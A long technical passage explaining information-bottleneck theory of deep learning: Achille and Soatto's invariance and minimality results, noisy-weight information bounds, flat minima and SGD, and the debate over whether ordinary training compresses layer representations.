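Achille and Soatto want a representation z to be sufficient, minimal, invariant and disentangled. Invariant means that I(z;n) = 0 for nuisances n, and disentangled means that the total correlation of z is as low as possible. Disentanglement should simplify the classifier's rule, because the relations between components then carry no information. Achille and Soatto argue that training needs to enforce only sufficiency and minimality. Invariance follows from the theorem below, and disentanglement depends on a separate argument about noisy layers.

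The definition of a nuisance n requires I(y;n) = 0. Achille and Soatto also considered I(y;n|x) = 0, which means that n adds no information about the task y once the input x is known, but rejected it as too weak. If x determines y, every variable meets that condition, including y itself.

Their first result is that x can always be written as f(y,n), where f is a deterministic function and n is independent of y, provided that y is discrete. For an input that is a single number, the construction is simple:

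1. Draw n uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of y.
2. For the given label y, take the distribution of x among inputs with that label.
3. Let x be the value at quantile n of that distribution. At n = 0.5, for instance, x is the median input for its label.

The result has the correct joint distribution of x and y. An image consists of many numbers, but a reversible (though highly discontinuous) mapping can pack them into a single number, so the same construction applies.

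This n is a mathematical device and need not resemble lighting or pose. The same value of n may correspond to a dark photograph of a cat and a bright one of a dog. The choice of n is also not unique. In the three-bit example, where x = (y, n1, n2), let m be 1 when y and n1 differ and 0 otherwise. Then m is also independent of y, and (y, m, n2) determines x, as (y, n1, n2) does. But m and n1 together determine y, so two variables can each be a nuisance while the pair is not. The representation z = y carries no information about m or n1 separately, but it carries one bit about the pair.

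Information theorists know the decomposition as the functional representation lemma, and probability theorists as noise outsourcing.

### The inequality, line by line

Let z be sufficient for y, and let n be a nuisance that influences z only through x. Then

I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;n) + I(z;y) = I(z;n) + I(x;y)

Each step has its own reason:

1. I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n). The label and the nuisance reach z only through x, so (y,n) → x → z is a Markov chain and the data processing inequality applies.
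2. I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n). By the chain rule, information about a pair is the information about one member plus the information about the other once the first is known.
3. I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;y). Because y and n are independent, H(y|n) = H(y). Learning n in addition to z cannot raise the average uncertainty about y, so H(y|z,n) ≤ H(y|z). Hence H(y) − H(y|z,n) is at least H(y) − H(y|z).
4. I(z;y) = I(x;y). This is the definition of sufficiency.

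Moving I(x;y) to the other side gives the theorem:

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

In the three-bit example, I(x;y) is 1 bit. With n = (n1, n2), the limit is 2 bits for z = x, 1 bit for z = (y, n1) and zero for z = y. In all three cases, the limit equals the information z actually contains about n. The limit can be loose for a single nuisance. For example, z = (y, n1) contains no information about n2, but the limit is still 1 bit.

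The inequality can fail if the representation is not sufficient or if the nuisances are not independent of y. The representation (n1, n2) is not sufficient, and it carries 2 bits about the nuisances, when the inequality's limit would be 1. If n were a copy of y, z = y would carry 1 bit about n, when the limit would be 0.

Only step 4 uses sufficiency, so the bound from step 3, I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y), holds for every representation. The right-hand side equals I(z;x|y), which Ian Fischer's version of the bottleneck penalizes. His penalty therefore directly limits nuisance information, even while the representation is still far from sufficient.

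In a question-and-answer appendix, Achille and Soatto answer the objection that a minimal representation is invariant by definition. They say that compression and invariance are different, and that they knew of no earlier proof except for special cases such as clustering and small perturbations. The three-bit example supports this distinction, since (y, n1) and (n1, n2) have the same number of bits but the second has twice as much information about the nuisances.

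### The converse and its residual

The inequality shows that low excess information forces low sensitivity. The converse requires a nuisance that accounts for all the excess, and the decomposition supplies one. If x = f(y,n), the pair (y,n) contains everything in x, so step 1 becomes an equality. What remains is

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε, with ε = I(z;y|n) − I(x;y)

Step 3 shows that ε cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed H(y|x), because I(z;y|n) is at most H(y), and I(x;y) = H(y) − H(y|x). (The published proof prints I(x;z) instead of I(x;y) at one point, which does not affect the result.) When the input determines the label, H(y|x) and ε are both zero. A sufficient representation is then invariant to all nuisances exactly when I(z;x) equals its minimum, I(x;y).

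Achille and Soatto suggest that ε can generally be ignored, since H(y|x) is usually zero or much smaller than I(z;x). *Representation Learning and Information Bottleneck* (2019), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, omits ε. With ten classes, ε is at most 3.3 bits, which is negligible if the representation holds thousands of bits. But a nearly minimal representation may hold only a few bits, so ε can be a large share of the total.

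For tasks with long answers, such as captions, there is a better limit on ε. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) strengthened the decomposition by showing that some n captures nearly all of the information in x that y does not supply. In *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) state this guarantee in a form that, for z = x, limits ε to log₂(I(x;y) + 1) + 4 bits for a suitable n. If an image determines 100 bits of a caption and leaves 1,000 undetermined, this limit is about 10.7 bits instead of 1,000.

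Coban and colleagues also worked out when ε can be exactly zero for z = x. Any two labels that can produce the same input must produce it with equal probability. This condition is sufficient with two labels, but may not be with three or more. Deciding whether ε can be zero is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no fast method for every case.

### Bottlenecks and stacked layers

The theorem has three consequences for networks. The simplest is that minimizing the IB objective in the limit of small β yields a representation that is both minimal sufficient and maximally insensitive to the nuisance n, meaning that no sufficient representation has a lower I(z;n). *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) draws the practical lesson that a designer can reduce the information in the representation instead of imposing invariance by hand.

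Cvitkovic and Koliander point out that I(z;x) can be infinite when inputs are continuous and z is a noiseless function of them. In that case, the theorem sets no limit on nuisance information. Noise in z can make the limit finite, and Achille and Soatto describe their notion of representation as intrinsically stochastic.

Another consequence concerns a bottleneck between two layers, x → z1 → z2. A pooling layer, which summarizes neighbouring activations, can create one, and so can dropout noise. Since z2 depends on x only through z1, I(z2;x) is at most I(z1;z2). If z2 is still sufficient, then

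I(z2;n) ≤ I(z1;z2) − I(x;y)

If the connection passes at most 20 bits and the task takes up 3.3 of them, z2 contains at most 16.7 bits of information about any nuisance, however complicated.

The same reasoning extends to a stack of layers x → z1 → … → zL. By the data processing inequality, no layer contains more information about a nuisance than the layer before it. Achille and Soatto conclude that if the last layer is sufficient, it is more insensitive to nuisances than all the earlier ones. Strictly, it is only at least as insensitive, because a layer that copies or reversibly recodes its input loses no information. Soatto and Chiuso had argued for depth on the grounds that each layer can handle a small deformation and the layers together can handle a large one. The 2017 argument doesn't require the nuisances to be deformations.

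The condition on the last layer matters because layers can lose task information as easily as nuisance information. In the three-bit example, a one-bit bottleneck might pass n1 instead of y. Achille and Soatto caution that adding layers does not always help, because larger networks are harder to train to sufficiency. In architectures with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back later, the individual layers do not form a Markov chain, but the blocks that enclose the skip connections do.

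### When the labels are noisy

The strict form of the result, in which a minimal sufficient representation has no information about nuisances, requires the input to determine the label. Suppose instead that four inputs are equally likely, and that y = 1 has probability 0.9 for the first two and 0.2 for the other two.

The minimal sufficient z merges inputs that imply the same distribution over y. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) note in *Trimming the Independent Fat* that it is unique up to relabeling. Here the merging leaves two equally likely groups, so z holds 1 bit. The entropy of y is about 0.993 bits, of which 0.595 remain once x is known, so I(x;y) is about 0.40 bits. The theorem's upper bound on the information z holds about a nuisance is therefore about 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 bits.

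Some nuisance information is unavoidable. If y and n together determine x, they also determine z, so

I(z;n) = 1 − I(z;y|n) ≥ 1 − H(y)

which is about 0.007 bits. The exact amount depends on which n completes the decomposition. The smallest possible value is about 0.08 bits. A formula from Coban and colleagues for two-valued tasks gives the largest:

| Representation | I(z;x), bits | I(z;y), bits | Limit from the theorem, bits | Most information about any nuisance, bits |
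|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs kept apart | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The quantile construction reaches the 0.30 bits. With the inputs in the order given, x falls in the first group when n is below 0.11 and in the second when n is above 0.82, whatever the label. Between those values, x falls in the first group when y is 1 and in the second when y is 0. Knowing z therefore gives some information about n.

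Grouping removes one bit of nuisance information, namely which member of the group occurred. It cannot remove more, because merging the groups would lose information about y. The minimal representation is therefore maximally insensitive to the nuisance but not invariant to it.

The equation with ε does not quite prove that this holds in general, because ε changes with z. For discrete variables, it does hold, because the minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient representation. By the data processing inequality, it therefore cannot contain more information about any nuisance than any of them does.

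Noisy labels can leave a lot of nuisance information in the representation even when ε is zero. Let y be a fair bit, and let the image show y half the time and be blank otherwise. The three possible images imply different probabilities for y, so a sufficient representation z must distinguish all three. It holds 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 are about the task. Whether the image is blank is independent of y, yet z carries a full bit about it, which is exactly the theorem's limit. This is a simple case of occlusion, in which a sufficient representation must record that the object is hidden because that makes the label uncertain.

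In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) sets the stricter target I(z;x) = I(z;y) = I(x;y), at which I(z;n) must be zero. He acknowledges that, in general, there may be no representation that reaches it, but expects powerful models to come close in practice because common image datasets give each distinct image a single label. However, an image with only one label in a dataset does not necessarily have only one possible label in the world. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 also gets a single label, and in a dataset where no image occurs twice, even random labels look like a deterministic function of the image.

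### What the theorem leaves out

Relabeling the head counts in the coin example left them just as minimal, and any invertible recoding of z leaves every quantity in the theorem unchanged. Achille and Soatto use this freedom to choose the version with the lowest total correlation. Suppose that z consists of a fair bit a and an independent bit b that equals 1 a tenth of the time. Replacing b with a bit that records whether a and b differ loses no information, but raises total correlation from zero to 0.53 bits. This criterion doesn't always single out one code, because if b is also fair, both versions have a total correlation of zero.

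A representation with little information can still have many components, since a thousand copies of one bit contain no more information than the original bit. Achille and Soatto state that they minimize information content, not dimension, so counting the units in a layer does not test their claim.

A more serious gap is that the theorem does not cover features correlated with the label. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in a set of photographs, and that grass appears behind 90 percent of the cows and 10 percent of the camels. The background has 0.53 bits of information about the label, so it is not a nuisance under the definition, and the theorem sets no limit on how much of it z keeps. If the animal is always visible, the minimal representation is just the label. If the animal is sometimes hidden, a sufficient representation must keep the background in those photographs, because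 it is the only evidence left. That evidence would point to the wrong label if the classifier were later given photographs of cows on sand.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) offers a partial remedy by defining a representation z as invariant to a nuisance if the nuisance has no further influence on z once the relevant factor is known. If the relevant factor is the animal, the background may be correlated with z, but only through the animal. Minimality still implies this kind of invariance, but the paper calls a representation minimal only if the relevant factor alone determines it. No sufficient representation meets that condition when the animal is sometimes hidden.

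The theorem is also about the true distribution of x and y, but a network learns from a sample, in which a nuisance may match the label by chance. Fischer cites a 2010 result by Shamir and colleagues that the gap between the true I(z;x) and its value on N training examples is on the order of 2^I/√N, where I is the training-set value in bits. For 50,000 examples and a representation of 3.3 bits, this ratio is about 0.04. It doubles with every bit and reaches 1 at about 8 bits, so the result offers little assurance for a representation of hundreds of bits.

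Achille and Soatto assume that z is sufficient on the test data. They point out that they never explicitly assume that training and test data have the same distribution, but concede that sufficiency on the test data may be unattainable if the two distributions are entirely different.

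## From information in the weights to the representation, 2017 to 2018

The invariance theorem concerns representations that are already close to minimal, but ordinary training does not penalize I(z;x). Sufficiency and minimality also concern inputs the network has yet to see, while training uses only past examples. For this reason Soatto and Achille (2019), in the lecture slides *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*, call the bottleneck on activations "wishful thinking".

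The invariance theorem appears in a paper first released as *On the Emergence of Invariance and Disentangling in Deep Representations* (2017). The paper's second half moves the bottleneck to the weights, because they are all that a trained network retains of its training data. Achille and Soatto argue that limiting the information in the weights reduces overfitting and also limits the information in the activations, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) imposes such a limit without an explicit penalty. The last claim has the weakest support, and the case for minimality in ordinary networks depends on it.

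### How memorizing lowers the loss

Let X be all the inputs in the training set D, Y their labels, and w the trained weights. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the distribution that produced the data. Achille and Soatto treat θ as a random variable, so a dataset can carry information about it. They split the cross-entropy, summed over the training set, into four parts:

H_{p,q}(Y|X,w) = H(Y|X,θ) + I(Y;θ|X,w) + E KL(p(Y|X,w)‖q(Y|X,w)) − I(Y;w|X,θ)

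Here q stands for the probabilities that the network outputs, and p for the true ones.

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H(Y\|X,θ) | Intrinsic error | Uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution |
| I(Y;θ\|X,w) | Sufficiency | What the labels reveal about the distribution that the weights have failed to capture |
| E KL(p‖q) | Efficiency | Extra loss because the network's outputs differ from the best predictions its weights allow |
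| −I(Y;w\|X,θ) | Overfitting | What the weights record about these particular labels beyond what the distribution implies |

Cross-entropy equals H(Y|X,w) plus the KL term, as it did for activations. Learning θ as well would reduce H(Y|X,w) by the sufficiency term, leaving H(Y|X,w,θ), which equals the intrinsic error minus the overfitting information.

Only the overfitting term is negative, so a network can lower its loss by memorizing. Suppose the labels of four training examples come from fair coin flips. The intrinsic error is 4 bits, because neither the images nor the distribution helps predict the flips. A network that stores all four labels has an overfitting term of −4 bits and a total loss of zero, but it does no better than chance on new examples.

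Adding I(Y;w|X,θ) back to the loss would cancel this incentive, but nobody can compute it without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto use an upper bound instead:

I(Y;w|X,θ) ≤ I(w;D|θ) ≤ I(w;D)

The first inequality holds because D contains the inputs as well as the labels. The second follows from the chain θ → D → w, which gives I(w;D) = I(w;θ) + I(w;D|θ). The bound therefore also counts I(w;θ), the knowledge about the distribution that the weights ought to have. A penalty on I(w;D) discourages learning along with memorizing, and its coefficient has to balance the two:

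L = H_{p,q}(Y|X,w) + β I(w;D)

This is the information bottleneck with the dataset in place of the input and the weights in place of the representation. The first term is a sum over N examples, so averaging the loss means dividing β by N too.

### Information as tolerance to noise

Computing I(w;D) exactly would require the distribution of trained weights over every dataset that might have occurred. Achille and Soatto replace that distribution with a fixed prior p(w), as they had done for activations. The substitute, KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)), is an upper bound on I(w;D) when averaged over datasets. For q(w|D) they multiply each learned weight ŵᵢ by log-normal noise:

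wᵢ = εᵢ ŵᵢ, with log εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean −αᵢ/2 and variance αᵢ

In Information Dropout, α was the standard deviation of the log-noise, but here it is the variance. The mean of −αᵢ/2 keeps the average of εᵢ at 1. With the log-uniform prior that Kingma and colleagues had used for weights, the divergence is

Ĩ(w;D) = −½ Σ log αᵢ + constant

By this measure, a weight holds little information if heavy noise in it hardly changes how well the network works. Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 adds 2.30 nats, about the information in a label with ten equally likely values. As in Information Dropout, the improper prior leaves the constant arbitrary. Achille and Soatto set it to zero, so the measure is negative for a weight with α above 1.

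The same penalty appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the test error of a network with random weights. They use its training error and the divergence of its weight distribution from a prior that someone chose before seeing the data. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, use a version due to David McAllester. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, then for any fixed β above ½, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

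test loss ≤ [training loss + (β/N)(KL(q(w|D)‖p(w)) + log(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2β))

Here the training loss is an average over examples. Apart from the log(1/δ) term, the expression in square brackets is the regularized loss divided by N, so minimizing that loss also minimizes an upper bound on the test loss. With 50,000 examples, a training loss of 0.05 and β = 1, a divergence of 5,000 nats means the test loss is at most about 0.30. If the divergence is 50,000 nats, or one nat per example, the bound is 2.1, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

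The log-uniform prior gives no such guarantee. It is improper, so its arbitrary constant can take any value and the bound is vacuous, as the paper that uses it acknowledges. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017, using Gaussian distributions for both the prior and the weights. But Achille and colleagues point out that in typical deep networks, describing the millions of weights takes far more information than describing the labels. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels take about 115,000 nats to describe, and with a description far longer than that, the weights could simply be storing every label.

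### From noisy weights to a limited representation

Noise in the weights makes a layer's output noisy, and noisy outputs carry limited information about the input. Achille and Soatto work this out for a linear layer z = Wx in which all weights have the same noise variance α. The calculation for one unit runs as follows:

1. The noise factor ε has variance e^α − 1. For a given input x, the unit's output therefore has variance (e^α − 1) Σⱼ ŵⱼ² xⱼ².
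2. If the components of x are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the output's total variance, over inputs and noise together, is e^α Σⱼ ŵⱼ² E[xⱼ²].
3. When the unit has many inputs, Σⱼ ŵⱼ² xⱼ² stays close to its average. The noise then makes up a fraction (e^α − 1)/e^α = 1 − e^(−α) of the total variance.
4. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the unit's information about x is minus half the logarithm of that fraction, g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)).

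Because the noise is independent from unit to unit, the information in the separate units adds up to exactly I(x;z) + TC(z), where TC is the total correlation. A layer of dim(z) units thus satisfies

g(α) ≤ [I(x;z) + TC(z)] / dim(z) ≤ g(α) + c

The correction c is at most 1 nat and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of inputs. I(x;z) and TC(z) are both nonnegative, so a low upper bound on their sum limits both. By the invariance theorem, a sufficient representation can then contain little nuisance information.

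| Noise variance α | Information per weight, −½ ln α, nats | g(α), nats per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.55 | 0.03 |

For small α the two columns are nearly equal, so a unit carries about as much information about each input as one of its weights carries about the training set. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 units at α = 0.1, the weights hold about 115,000 nats about the training set by this measure, while the activations hold at most about 118 nats about an image if c is negligible.

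The formula for information in the weights implies α = exp(−2Ĩ/dim(W)), where dim(W) is the number of weights. The June 2018 version of the paper omits the 2 and prints exp(−Ĩ/dim(W)). For weights that hold 1.15 nats each, the printed relation gives α = 0.32 and g = 0.65 instead of 0.1 and 1.18. The paper also calls g an increasing function, but g decreases as α rises and increases with the information in the weights. Neither slip changes the direction of the effect.

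The result depends on a long list of assumptions:

- The layer is linear. A nonlinear function applied afterwards can only reduce I(x;z), so the upper limit on I(x;z) survives, but the two-sided result for the sum need not.
- The noise is multiplicative and log-normal, has the same variance throughout the layer, and is independent for every weight.
- Whoever reads z does not know which noise values the weights took.
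- Both the overall distribution of each output and its distribution for a given input are close to Gaussian. The central limit theorem makes this plausible when many inputs contribute and no few of them dominate.
- The inputs are uncorrelated, and their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, has a uniform bound. The lower limit also needs inputs with mean zero.
- The relation between α and Ĩ uses the log-uniform prior with its arbitrary constant set to zero.

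Real inputs violate the assumption of no correlation most clearly, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Suppose that 1,000 inputs all carry the same Gaussian value and a unit weights them equally. The noise in the separate weights largely averages out, and at α = 1 the unit carries about 3.8 nats, about three times the supposed maximum of 1.23. Inputs from a previous ReLU layer also do not have mean zero, because they are never negative.

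The assumption about the decoder that reads z matters because trained networks normally run with fixed weights. A decoder trained on such a network can adapt to those exact weights, so the noise does not limit what it can recover from z. In the later notion of effective information, the noise is explicitly hypothetical.

For several layers, Achille and Soatto combine the one-layer limit with the data processing inequality. The last layer can carry no more information about the input than the tightest earlier layer lets through:

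I(z_L;x) ≤ min over layers k < L of dim(z_k) [g(αₖ) + 1]

They caution that this bound need not be tight. It takes the smallest single limit and ignores losses that accumulate from layer to layer. Because of the 1 inside the brackets, the bound also stays at or above one nat per unit in the narrowest layer, however noisy the weights become. If that layer has 100 units, the bound is at least 100 nats, while specifying a ten-way label takes only 2.30. The bound can show that noisy weights restrict a deep network's representation, but it cannot show that the representation is close to minimal unless some layer has only a few units.

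### Experiments with an explicit penalty

The penalty's most exact prediction concerns random labels, which standard image classifiers can fit perfectly, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016. Suppose that 10,000 images each have one of ten labels chosen at random. Guessing leaves a total cross-entropy of 23,026 nats. Memorizing every label removes this loss but puts at least 23,026 nats of information into the weights, which adds β times that amount to the objective. It is therefore best to memorize every label when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1. This threshold does not depend on the size of the dataset or the architecture.

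Achille and Soatto trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with random labels: a small AlexNet, a ResNet and All-CNN, which has only convolutional layers. In all three, training error jumped sharply near β = 1. They also measured how much information the weights needed as they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones. Fully random labels required about 3 nats more per example than the true labels, compared with the 2.30 nats in a ten-way label. Some excess is unsurprising, since Ĩ is an upper bound. If a label takes 3 nats to store, memorizing stops being worthwhile at a β of about 0.77, which is still close to the predicted value.

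With the true labels, the networks fit the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, because a general rule is stored in the weights once but lowers the loss on many examples. If a rule takes 5,000 nats to store and reduces the total loss by 100,000, learning it is worthwhile for any β below 20. Consistent with this, the information needed to memorize random labels grew in proportion to the dataset, while the amount needed to fit true labels without overfitting levelled off.

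When Achille and Soatto widened All-CNN on CIFAR-10, its test error levelled off instead of rising. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more complex, because simple models miss real patterns (bias) and complex ones fit accidents of the sample (variance). Test error did follow this curve when they varied β instead, and was high when the information in the weights was either very low or very high. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of complexity here, and Ĩ is a better one, at least for networks trained to reduce it.

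The last experiment tested whether less information in the weights leads to less nuisance information in the representation. The authors covered parts of MNIST digits with ten randomly placed squares of 4 by 4 pixels. The task y was the digit and the nuisance n was the pattern of squares. For each of several values of β, they trained a classifier and then estimated I(z;n) with a second network, a discriminator.

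The discriminator received a representation z and an occlusion pattern n, and had to tell whether z came from an image with that pattern or from an image with an arbitrary one. If its probability for the second answer is d, an ideal discriminator satisfies

log [p(z|n)/p(z)] = log [(1 − d)/d]

Averaging this quantity over matching pairs of z and n gives I(z;n). As the information in the weights fell, the estimate fell too, while the representation's information about the digit stayed nearly constant, as the theory predicts. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on the discriminator, and the authors say the approximation comes with no guarantee. The occlusion pattern may only have become harder to read out, as with the digits pasted over photographs.

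In all these experiments, the authors added the penalty to the loss and varied β to control the information. The experiments provide good evidence that the penalty works and some evidence that it reduces nuisance information. They do not test whether a network trained without the penalty ends up in the same state.

### Whether gradient descent limits the information by itself

Soatto and Achille concede that the information term "is not there in practice" and attribute its effect to SGD. The 2017 paper connects SGD to this effect through flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely alter the loss. SGD seems to favour such minima, and they hold little information because their weights don't need to be specified precisely. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had linked flatness to short descriptions of the weights.

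The noise model makes this precise. Let hᵢ be the curvature of the loss along weight i, meaning how quickly its slope changes there. Near a minimum, a small amount of noise raises the expected loss by about ½ hᵢ ŵᵢ² αᵢ, while the penalty on that weight is −½ β log αᵢ. The sum is lowest at αᵢ = β/(hᵢ ŵᵢ²), so

Ĩ(w;D) ≈ ½ Σ log(hᵢ ŵᵢ²/β)

Lower curvature thus means less information if the weights do not grow enough to offset it. Achille and Soatto published a looser bound that depends only on the total curvature and the total squared size of the weights.

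In March 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the flatness of a minimum in a ReLU network can change without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying the weights that enter a ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those that leave it by 10 changes no output, but it makes the curvature along the outgoing weights 100 times as large. Larger factors can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. Another common measure of flatness, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum where both sets of weights are nonzero.

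This objection applies more to flatness than to information. When the outgoing weights shrink by a factor of 10, their squares shrink by a factor of 100, which offsets the increase in curvature, so hᵢ ŵᵢ² and the estimate of Ĩ stay the same. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that KL divergence, unlike flatness, does not depend on how one parametrizes a network. The published bound, however, can change under rescaling. For two weights of size 1 with curvature 1, rescaling by 10 raises the bound by about 7.8 nats but leaves the estimate unchanged. Achille and Soatto also point out that they claim only that flat minima have low information, not that low-information minima are flat, so a sharp minimum that generalizes well does not contradict them.

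*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also gives evidence that flatness alone does not determine generalization. It reports that on synthetic tasks both flat and sharp models can generalize perfectly, and relates the difference in sharpness to the shape of the boundary between classes. Low curvature is therefore not necessary for good generalization, which is compatible with the one-way claim. The finding concerns test performance and does not show how much information these models hold in their weights.

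Even if flat minima always had low information, the argument would still need SGD to find them. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, offered the most direct derivation. SGD computes each step from a random batch, so the weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off. If the process runs long enough to reach a steady state, the distribution ρ of the weights minimizes

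E_ρ[Φ(w)] − (η/2b) H(ρ)

where η is the learning rate, b the batch size, H(ρ) the entropy of the weights and Φ a function that depends on the data and the architecture. Up to a constant, −H(ρ) is the KL divergence from a uniform prior, so this term acts like a penalty on information in the weights. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles its coefficient. Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that SGD contains an information bottleneck and therefore produces invariant representations.

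That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The function Φ matches the training loss only if the noise in the gradient is equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto measured this noise in three small networks and found that it was confined to between 0.3 and 2 percent of the available dimensions. With such uneven noise, SGD balances entropy against Φ rather than the training loss, and the weights where it spends most of its time need not be minima of that loss. Chaudhari and Soatto found signs that the weights instead move partly in loops.

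The theorem also doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the one-layer bound. Its implicit prior is uniform, while the bound uses a log-uniform one. The bound assumes independent noise on every weight, but SGD has almost no noise in most directions. The derivation further assumes that a unique steady state exists and that the part of the motion that causes the loops has no sources or sinks. The authors acknowledge that practical training takes discrete steps and lasts only a few epochs (passes through the data). To study the long-run behaviour, they trained a small network on 7-by-7-pixel digits for 100,000 epochs.

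Achille and colleagues approached the question through the time SGD takes to escape from a minimum. They measured sharpness with the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly small changes in the weights alter the network's predictions and approximates the curvature when the network fits its training data well. A classical formula from physics gives the average escape time for a process with equal noise in all directions. It implies that such a process tends to settle where the following quantity is low:

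training loss + (T/2) log|F|

The temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should favour flatter minima. The authors state that the formula does not apply to SGD because SGD's noise is uneven. They rely on later work that extends the formula to uneven noise, and on experiments in which SGD found flatter minima at higher temperatures.

They also tested the prediction in a setting where they could estimate the Shannon information I(w;D) itself. Each dataset had 100 numbers from a normal distribution, and a model with one parameter estimated their mean. Many values of the parameter gave the same estimate, but some lay in sharper parts of the loss than others, which imitates one feature of deep networks. As the batch size fell, SGD moved away from the sharp regions, and both the Fisher and the Shannon information decreased. This is direct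 evidence for the mechanism, although in a one-parameter model. Even in this model, the upper bound computed from Fisher information exceeded the Shannon information by orders of magnitude.

In their analysis, the Shannon information depends on both the flatness of the minimum and how far the final weights move when the training set changes slightly. If replacing one training image moves the weights to a distant region, the weights contain a lot of information about that image, even if both regions are flat. Explaining why SGD limits information therefore requires explaining its stability under such changes as well as its tendency to find flat minima.

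In a 2019 lecture, *Representation Learning, Information Theory and Control*, Achille concluded that SGD implicitly minimizes the information in the weights, but warned that "the claims are not proved". He also asked whether flat minima might be a by-product of good training instead of its cause. In experiments with Matteo Rovere and Soatto, he had trained networks on blurred images, to imitate a cataract in early life, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur ended too late, the networks never fully recovered, and even a short period of blur around epoch 40 did permanent damage. Networks were most vulnerable while the information in their weights was growing quickly, long before they approached a minimum. The flatness of the final minimum correlates with test performance, but these experiments suggest that much of that performance depends on what happens earlier in training.

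## The dispute over whether ordinary training compresses, 2017 to 2026

If SGD limits the information in the weights, the layers of an ordinary network should lose information about the input during training, although no term in the loss function rewards this. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (March 2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported measuring this decrease. For each layer z, they tracked the information about the input, I(z;x), and about the task, I(z;y), during training. The information plane plots I(z;x) on the horizontal axis and I(z;y) on the vertical axis. A sufficient layer is at the top of the plane, and a minimal sufficient layer is as far left as possible at that height.

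### Two phases in a small network

The task had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. Each input stood for one of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and the label depended only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of one another gives 64 groups, so a minimal sufficient representation holds at most 6 of the input's 12 bits. The labels were slightly noisy, with I(x;y) at about 0.99 bits.

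The networks had up to seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The units used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by SGD on cross-entropy, without regularization. To measure information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins, replaced every activation by its bin, and tabulated the results over all 4,096 patterns. They repeated this for 50 random starting points.

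Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input for thousands more. They called these periods fitting and compression. The transition came at about epoch 350. Until then, the average gradient was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, but afterwards the variation dominated. They argued that the weights then move randomly among settings with low training error, which removes information about the input that is not needed to predict the label.

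They knew the true distribution of x and y, so they could also compute the best achievable trade-off between the two kinds of information. The trained layers came close to it. They concluded that deep networks learn approximate minimal sufficient statistics, and suggested that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. But when they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the layers' information about the label, which complicates these claims.

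### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, then switched the activation function to ReLU (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, first presented in 2018). Using 100 bins between the lowest and highest activation, they found that information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, although the network still generalized well. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between activation functions under a different estimator.

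A single unit is enough to explain the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. Suppose a tanh unit receives a standard normal input multiplied by a weight w, and its output is sorted into 30 bins. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the measured information is about 4.9 bits. At w = 10 most outputs are so close to −1 or 1 that they fall in the two end bins, and the measured information drops to about 2.0 bits. It approaches 1 bit as w grows further. Since training usually starts with small weights and enlarges them, the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins of a given width.

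Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of SGD causes compression. They trained tanh networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness in its steps because it computes each one from the whole training set, and the networks compressed about as much as with SGD. The shift from large average gradients to noisy ones also appeared in networks that never compressed. The theoretical argument is also incomplete. Random wandering may maximize the entropy of the weights across many training runs, but this does not in general minimize I(z;x), which depends on how uncertain the input is given the activations of one trained network.

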